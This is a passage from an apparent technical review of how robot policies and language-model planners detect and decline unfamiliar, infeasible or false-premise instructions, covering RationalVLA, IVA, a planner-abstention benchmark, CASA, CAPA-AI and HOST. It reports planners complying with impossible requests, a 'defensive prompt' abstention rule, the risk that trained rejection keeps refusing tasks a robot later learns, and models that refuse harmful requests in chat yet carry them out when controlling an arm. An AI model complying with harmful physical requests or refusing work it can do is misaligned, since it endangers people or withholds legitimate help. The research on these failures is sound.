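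Tests on a real arm show a similar pattern. With reworded instructions, RationalVLA succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 16.7% for both the policy alone and the GPT-4o combination. When an impossible instruction came first, such as putting an out-of-reach watermelon into a bowl, RationalVLA completed the next task in 80% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the GPT-4o combination and 0% for the policy alone. Most of this gap was again already present with reworded instructions, when the robot had nothing to reject.

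A novelty detector can make a robot stop needlessly when an instruction is worded oddly, and understanding the wording helps the robot avoid this. When told to "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen", RationalVLA lifted the watermelon in 90% of trials.

### IVA: detect, clarify, act

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) use Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA) in *Do What?* to train a single VLA policy to answer in words when an instruction refers to something that isn't there. They call these false-premise instructions and pair them with valid ones for nine simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning a tap and closing a jar.

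In-domain false premises name a plausible object from a related task, such as "close the blue safe" when the scene contains a jar. Out-of-domain ones are absurd, such as "open the top elephant" when the scene contains a drawer. About 20% of the training episodes contain an out-of-domain instruction, and about 65% contain in-domain ones. The in-domain instructions appear in a tenth of an episode's steps, so the model also has to notice a false premise partway through a task.

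IVA handles an instruction in three stages:

1. **Detect.** The model compares the instruction with the camera image and writes either a movement or a reply in words.
2. **Clarify.** If the object is missing but a likely alternative is present, the reply points this out and suggests a correction, for example "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" If the request is absurd, the model reports that it can't find the object and ends the interaction.
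3. **Act.** If the instruction is valid, the model predicts the next joint movements and the path of the gripper. For an in-domain false premise, the scoring requires it to redirect the task to the right object.

The tests didn't measure how well IVA handles a reply such as "No, I meant the other one", because they ran in a single pass with no person to answer its questions.

The abstract by Hsieh and colleagues in the ACL Anthology, the conference publisher's archive, reports gains over unnamed baselines of 58.89% in detecting false premises and 27.89% in responding to them successfully. The published paper instead reports 97.56% and 50.78%, the same figures as the preprint.

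Only the larger figures fit the results table in Hsieh and colleagues' paper. The table's sole baseline is LLARVA, the policy that IVA extends, which was trained only on valid instructions and detected no false premises. IVA detected 100% of them in in-domain instructions and an average of 95.6% in out-of-domain ones, or 97.8% overall. The Anthology's lower figures may come from a comparison with a stronger baseline. Until that baseline is identified, the safest conclusion is that IVA detected nearly all the false premises in this test and LLARVA detected none.

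IVA did not get worse at valid instructions. It completed 42.7% of them and LLARVA completed 38.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Detection depended little on skill, since in the jar task IVA detected every false premise but never managed to close the jar. Its training had taught it to notice when a jar was missing, but not to recognize that it could not close one. It still scored 50% overall, because the score averages detection with success on valid instructions.

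### Eight reasons for a planner to abstain

RationalVLA and IVA were each trained on a prepared set of rejections. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* measures how often general-purpose models without such training abstain when they act as a robot's planner. Its benchmark pairs 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions, all of which the planner should decline or question.

To build it, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the objects in each photograph. They then used fixed rules to find possible faults, such as two identical bowls, and templates to turn these faults into instructions. The last column below pools the results of the six main models.

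| Category | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block", with several in view | 2.6% |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | 12.0% |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 25.0% |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 17.9% |
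| Contradictory instructions | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 23.7% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 11.6% |

"False premise" here covers only requests for something that is already the case, a narrower meaning than in Hsieh and colleagues' work. IVA's absent objects would count here as missing referents. The figure for physical infeasibility is less certain than the others because that category has only 50 instructions.

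The planners usually abstained when an object was plainly absent, if they abstained at all, and almost never when they had to choose between similar objects. Abstention also varied widely between models:

| Model | All instructions | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 19.6% |
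| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 9.5% |

Google designed Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 for robots, but it abstained less often than three of the five general models. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without extra reasoning and 9.8% with the most reasoning. More reasoning may give a model more chances to invent a way around the problem. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

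### What the defensive prompt added

The researchers then added an abstention policy, which they call a "defensive prompt", to the planner's prompt. It allows the model to decline and lists when it should. They also tested one worked example per category, with and without the policy. These tests used 1,000 of the instructions.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
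| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Defensive prompt | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Jang et al. and Hou et al. both found that similar sentences failed to stop VLA policies. The difference probably arises because a planner replies in text and is trained, in part, to follow written conditions. A few lines of text can therefore produce a large gain in a robot that has a planner in front of its policy.

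The size of the gain is harder to interpret because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Higher scores could therefore reflect either better judgement or a general reluctance to act. The defensive prompt also names the same kinds of fault that the benchmark contains, including smell, temperature and weight. The results show that planners can apply a list of faults, but not that they can recognise a fault missing from it.

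### Missing capability and missing training

Of the eight categories, missing capability is the closest to a new task type, but the two differ. The benchmark assumes a robot with a camera and a gripper, and a capability is missing if the instruction needs a sense or a moving part that this robot lacks. In practice, the category mostly covers missing senses, because the rules check for objects that people would judge by smell, sound or temperature.

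A household robot with a camera, a gripper and a microwave within reach has all the hardware it needs to heat a potato. If its training contained only fetching, it still hasn't learned how. Under the benchmark's definition, no capability is missing:

| Instruction | Suitable hardware | Training | Missing capability? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the potato on the counter" | Yes | Yes | No | Start |
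| "Heat the potato" | Yes | No | No | Withhold |
| "Does the potato smell bad?" | No | No | Yes | Withhold |

The distinction affects how a planner could find out what the robot can do. A robot's hardware rarely changes, and a builder can describe it in one sentence of the prompt. What a policy has learned is harder to state, may change with every software update and often isn't clear even to its builder. The benchmark's prompt lists grasping, moving, placing, pushing and pulling objects as things the planner can do. A planner could reasonably conclude that it can open a microwave and press the button, since the prompt doesn't list which tasks the policy has practised.

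Planners were bad at respecting even the simpler limit. GPT-5.4 often turned a question about smell, sound or softness into a physical test. For example, it proposed squeezing an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch, and it planned to carry an item to "an odor sensor area" that didn't exist. It could just as easily plan to use a heating skill that the robot doesn't have.

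The planner could get this information from a written list of tasks the robot has practised, like the list of actions that CLARA's infeasible class is based on, but the Yes-Man benchmark doesn't test such a list.

### Does rejection carry over to unlisted task types?

For a robot trained to reject, the important test is a task type that appears in neither its training tasks nor its rejection examples. Neither RationalVLA nor IVA was tested this way. RationalVLA's 159 test instructions are new sentences but belong to the same six categories as the training examples. IVA's false premises all concern absent objects. Yes-Man did not remove a category from the defensive prompt to see whether planners would still abstain on tasks in that category.

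There is no strong theoretical reason to expect carry-over either. Suppose a robot's training tasks use the verbs "push", "lift" and "open", and its rejection examples use "tie", "bend" and "step on". The robot could learn to accept only instructions whose verbs it has practised, or to accept everything except the three forbidden verbs. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but only the first would stop the robot from heating the potato.

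A wider range of rejected verbs should favour the first rule, because a short list of practised verbs is then simpler than a long list of forbidden ones. The choice of examples also matters. RAMA's motion examples are odd things to do to a block, while heating a potato is ordinary. A language model trained on thousands of recipes may learn to reject odd requests but still accept a sensible one that the robot can't carry out.

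Jang and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. Their hold-still training carried over to new neutral sentences but not to well-formed requests for absent objects. Each of those requests led to the same pattern of outcomes with and without the training. None of their rejection examples resembled a task, so training on a broader set might work better.

*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that an image-editing model, too, learned to refuse infeasible requests only when its training included examples of them. Training on both feasible and infeasible requests raised its refusal rate on infeasible ones from 0.4% to 93.0%, and it wrongly refused only 0.8% of feasible ones. A control trained on 38,224 feasible examples alone refused 0.3% of infeasible requests.

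The wording of the refusals also mattered, since replacing specific reasons in the training data with generic refusals lowered the refusal rate to 80.1%. This favours replies like IVA's, which name the missing object, over RationalVLA's standard apology. A specific reason such as "I have not practised heating" might also help with new task types, though nobody seems to have tried this with a robot.

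A model that refuses a request in text may still carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested language models on potentially harmful requests, some involving a burner or a toaster. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user made them in text, and 84% when the text presented them as tasks for a robot. When the models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18 to 25%, depending on the method of control. On a real robot, two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused in none of their 201 trials, although they had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text.

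The result shows that a builder can't assume a planner that refuses requests in conversation will still refuse them when it controls the arm. Those requests were harmful rather than unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show how the same models would respond to a task the arm had never learned, such as heating a potato.

Holding Heat & Place out of ALFRED's training data would test both CURE's familiarity term and trained rejection. To test trained rejection, researchers could train a robot on five of the other task types and use the sixth, Clean & Place, for the rejection examples. If the robot then rejected heating nearly as often as cleaning, while still accepting reworded versions of the five known types, its rejection would have extended to a task type absent from training. They should also repeat the test with other pairs of task types, since cleaning and heating are similar enough that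 success with this pair might not extend to folding a towel.

If rejection doesn't carry over, builders could add heating to the rejection examples, along with every other household chore they can think of. But the examples would cover only the chores on their list. When engineers later teach the robot to heat food, they would also have to remove the heating rejections and retrain the model, or it might keep refusing a task it can now do.

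## CASA and CAPA-AI: learning a task after it is found to be new

A robot that only declines unfamiliar tasks never learns to do them. CASA (2021) and CAPA-AI (2025) instead respond to a new task by learning it. CASA helps a person steer a robot arm, and requests demonstrations when the person's movements don't match any task on its list. CAPA-AI reduces a scene to keywords, compares them with stored keywords for known tasks, and adapts the response it has learned for the most similar one.

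### Confidence from a person's movements

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while software infers the person's goal and adds corrections. If the software can recognise only two goals, it may pull the arm towards one of them when the person wants something else. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) presents CASA, which is designed to stop helping in such cases.

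CASA stores each known task as a cost function, which gives a lower number to a better path. For reaching a goal, the cost is the arm's distance from the goal, added up over the path. For a skill such as pouring, it can be a neural network learned from demonstrations. CASA then works out how wasteful the person's movements would be as an attempt at each known task:

extra cost = cost so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start

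β = *t* × *k* / (2 × (λ + extra cost))

Here β is the confidence that the movements fit the task, *t* is the number of time steps so far, *k* is the number of dimensions in each command, and λ is a constant that stops β from growing without limit. Multiplying by *t* accounts for small steering errors that add up over time.

The arm's movement blends the person's command with the software's correction. The person's share is 1/β for the most likely task, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* = 20, *k* = 3 and λ = 1. A person reaching for a known cup has an extra cost of 5, so β = 60/12 = 5 and the person's share is 20%. If the person heads for the microwave instead, the extra cost for the best-fitting known task might be 59. Then β = 60/120 = 0.5, and the person has full control. If β is below a threshold for every known task, CASA treats the task as missing from its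 list.

Zurek and colleagues also tested a more common measure, the probability of each known goal given the movements so far. These probabilities must add up to 1, even when the person wants none of the known goals. When the person moved toward an unknown goal, the probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1 because that goal fitted the movements slightly less badly than the other. A robot using this measure would have taken all control away from the person. CASA avoids the problem by measuring each task's fit separately.

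### Demonstrations and the user study

Once CASA detects a missing task, the person demonstrates it by steering the arm. The software then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a cost function under which the demonstrated movements would be good choices. It adds this function to its list and can then help with the task.

The researchers first tested CASA with expert operators on a simulated seven-joint arm. The three tasks were reaching a known goal, reaching an unknown goal, and pouring from a cup at an unknown place. An older assistance method, which takes more control as the arm nears a known goal, pulled the arm off course in both unknown tasks. CASA left the operator in control at first, then gave increasing help after learning from demonstrations.

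Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, then did the same tasks using a keyboard. They gave five demonstrations of each new task.

| Stage | CASA compared with no assistance | CASA compared with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Less effort and error | About the same |
| New tasks, before learning | About the same | Less effort and error |
| New goal, after learning | Less effort, no gain in accuracy | Not tested statistically |
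| Pouring, after learning | Less effort, smoother movement | Not tested statistically |

Effort was the number of keys pressed. On new tasks before learning, CASA had statistically significantly lower effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005) than the older method. Effort also fell significantly after learning (p < 0.0001). On the new tasks, users rated every method poorly except CASA after learning, so they seem to have valued the new skill much more than the robot's restraint.

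### When a new task starts like an old one

CASA did much worse in an independent test on a real arm. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained it to drop a lemon into a pan, then had ten people use the arm to pour soup into the pan. After adding pouring to its training, they tested it on stirring. They capped the robot's share of control at 60% so that a person could always overrule it. The robot's share stayed close to the cap on both new tasks, when it should have dropped, and people took longer than they did without help.

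The researchers built this version of CASA to compare with their own method, so it may not match the original. A learned cost function with very small values could also make any movement look like a good fit. But the result is plausible, because all three tasks begin by picking something up and moving it to the pan. "Heat the potato" similarly starts like a fetching task.

Their own method, SARI, trains a network to distinguish a person's past movements from artificially distorted copies. It returns control to the person when new movements look more like the copies, and it did so correctly for both pouring and stirring. Each model took under 10 minutes to train, compared with over 8 hours for CASA. In their mathematical analysis, SARI's error is largest when a new goal is close to a known one but not identical.

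### Counting shared keywords

CAPA-AI does not need a person to steer the robot. *Cognitive Agentic AI* (Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on a humanoid robot that watches a person and makes a suitable remark. The robot has ten sentences for each of 14 known activities, such as drinking and cleaning. One model describes the camera images in words, and another reduces the descriptions to keywords. The stored keywords for drinking include "drinking" (1,900 occurrences), "coffee" (1,400) and "stairs" (1,200), so they describe the surroundings as well as the activity.

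To compare a new scene's keywords *W* with those of a known task *T*, CAPA-AI uses the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two lists together:

J(*T*, *W*) = |*T* ∩ *W*| / |*T* ∪ *W*|

Here are two invented lists:

- Fetch: potato, counter, pick up, plate, carry
- Heat: potato, counter, pick up, microwave, switch on

They share three of seven different items, so J = 3/7, or about 0.43. CAPA-AI then multiplies J by the conditional probability of each new keyword given the known task:

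score(*T*) ∝ J(*T*, *W*) × P(*w*₁ | *T*) × P(*w*₂ | *T*) × …

P(*w* | *T*) is the word's share of all keyword occurrences stored for the task. For drinking, "coffee" accounts for 1,400 of 7,200 occurrences, or 19%. A word that has never occurred with a task has a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so "microwave" would rule out fetching in this example. Software usually prevents this by giving unseen words a small probability, but Ghamati and colleagues don't describe such a step.

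The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the scores need scaling before they can serve as percentages. If the software scales them to add up to 100% over the known tasks, it brings back the problem CASA avoids, in which a poor match can score highly just because the others are worse.

### Reusing an old response

If the similarity is above 90%, CAPA-AI treats the task as known. If it is between 60% and 90%, CAPA-AI treats the task as new but similar enough for transfer learning, in which the robot starts from what it learned for another task. It copies the response for the most similar task, tries it and adjusts its policy using feedback. For example, when someone was eating, it reused what it had learned for drinking. It also treated using a tissue as cleaning, and lying down as sitting down.

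Ghamati and colleagues leave tasks with less than 60% similarity to future work and propose that the robot explore to gather more data. Heating, with an index of 0.43, would fall into this group if J were the only measure of similarity. Exploring is reasonable for a robot that chooses sentences, but a robot exploring a microwave's buttons would be doing what withholding is meant to prevent.

The researchers trained the system on a collection of 26,804 video clips and tested it on two other collections, with 16 and 9 activities. They report 89% accuracy in detecting novelty on those two collections, and 80% accuracy in adapting during a 30-minute session with the real robot. They don't give the number of activities in that session or a separate false-alarm rate. The results are encouraging for choosing remarks, but they provide little evidence about physical tasks. A robot can follow an odd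 remark with a better one, but if it starts a fire, feedback comes too late to prevent the damage.

### One new item in a long list

An owner can read CAPA-AI's keywords and see why two tasks matched, which is impossible with CURE's task vector. But the Jaccard index gives every keyword the same weight, so a dangerous new keyword counts for less when the tasks share more keywords. Suppose a robot has learned to store a potato in the microwave, and eight keywords describe that task. If heating the potato adds only "switch on", the index is 8/9, or 0.89, and a robot using the 90% cut-off would treat heating as new. If a more detailed description of the kitchen raised the number of shared keywords to ten, the index would be 10/11, or 0.91, and the robot would treat heating as known, even though switching on the microwave can start a fire.

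Comparing actions instead of scenes helps a little. *Decompose and Recompose* (2026) finds useful demonstrations by applying the Jaccard index to the verbs in a robot's plan and to pairs of consecutive verbs. Storing the potato uses "pick up", "open", "put" and "close", so its verbs have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.80, to those of a task that adds "switch on". Checking the plan against a list of practised skills would stop the robot at "switch on", however many other verbs match.

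CASA's confidence depends on what a person does, so background objects can't inflate it in this way. But CASA can't assess a spoken instruction before anyone moves the arm, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether to start "heat the potato". It is useful while the owner shows the robot how to do the task.

### Who teaches the robot, and how

CASA's users had to steer an arm five times for each new task, which may be too much for an owner who bought a robot to avoid doing chores. Newer systems ask for less. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, present a robot that needs one video of a person doing the task. It compares the instruction and the scene with those of its stored videos:

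similarity = ω × instruction similarity + (1 − ω) × scene similarity

The constant ω sets the balance between the two. If no stored video passes a threshold, the robot requests a new one. It then follows the video without changing the policy's weights. The robot took an average of 29 seconds to acquire a task, and it succeeded in 62% of trials on tasks whose skills were absent from its training data. The best competing policy reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task, which took more than four hours for each task.

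An owner may also be able to coach a robot by talking to it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test close to the potato example, in which the company told its robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step spoken instructions. After several coaching sessions, the company trained a second model to generate those steps, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

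The company had collected no demonstrations of this task, but after a long search it found two training episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related outside data. The accompanying paper, *π0.7* (2026), acknowledges that such broad training data makes it hard to measure how new an instruction is.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The right number depends on how informative the demonstrations are. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot decide when to stop asking. The robot samples many possible versions of what the person wants, all consistent with the demonstrations, and calculates how badly its policy would do under each. It stops when

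P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

Regret is 0 if the policy is as good as possible and 1 if it is no better than acting at random. The person chooses the limit ε and the confidence α.

In a study with 11 people, with ε set to 0.3 and α to 0.95, the robot stopped after participants had demonstrated what to do in 22% of the possible situations in a grid world and 25% in a driving game. Two simpler stopping rules needed 45 to 69%. The method also tolerates some bad teaching. In simulation, it stopped too early less than 5% of the time when up to about 20% of the demonstrations were poor.

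All these tests ran on a computer, and the method assumes that the robot can work out and carry out a good policy once it knows the person's aim. A builder can therefore use the method to check whether the robot has understood what "heat the potato" requires, but not to estimate how often its gripper will drop a hot plate.

### Familiar before competent

Adding heating to the known tasks raises its familiarity immediately, whether or not the robot can do it. HOST stores each new video, so the next similar request counts as known. The robot succeeded about as often with a stored video as with a new one, but it still failed almost four times in ten. With CURE, retraining the RND predictor on heating examples would likewise lower the novelty score for heating. CAPA-AI updates its keywords after every interaction, so repeated attempts could make a task look familiar even if they went badly.

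A builder should therefore record separately whether the robot has examples of a task and whether it has permission to do the task alone:

| Stage | Familiarity of heating | Evidence of competence | Response to "heat the potato" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Low | None | Withhold and ask for a demonstration |
| Demonstrations added | High | None | Start only in a safe test |
| Supervised trials | High | Growing | Start only while someone watches |
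| Enough good trials | High | Measured | Start |

The number of trials needed depends on the acceptable risk. In the earlier example, the robot could heat a potato only if the chance of harm was below 2%. If *n* independent trials all pass without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The limit is 45% after five trials and takes 149 trials to fall below 2%. An owner who supervised one trial a day would need about five months. A manufacturer could pool trials from many kitchens, as long as the kitchens resemble the owner's and the robots use the same version of the policy.

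Learning to heat can also make the robot worse at tasks it already knew. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three policies on a new task and tested them on seven known tasks before and after. With 50 demonstrations of the new task, the policies kept only 20 to 43% of their earlier success on the known ones. The known tasks would look as familiar as before, since their examples would still be in the training data. A builder who fine-tunes a robot to heat potatoes should therefore test its fetching again before allowing it to do either task unsupervised.
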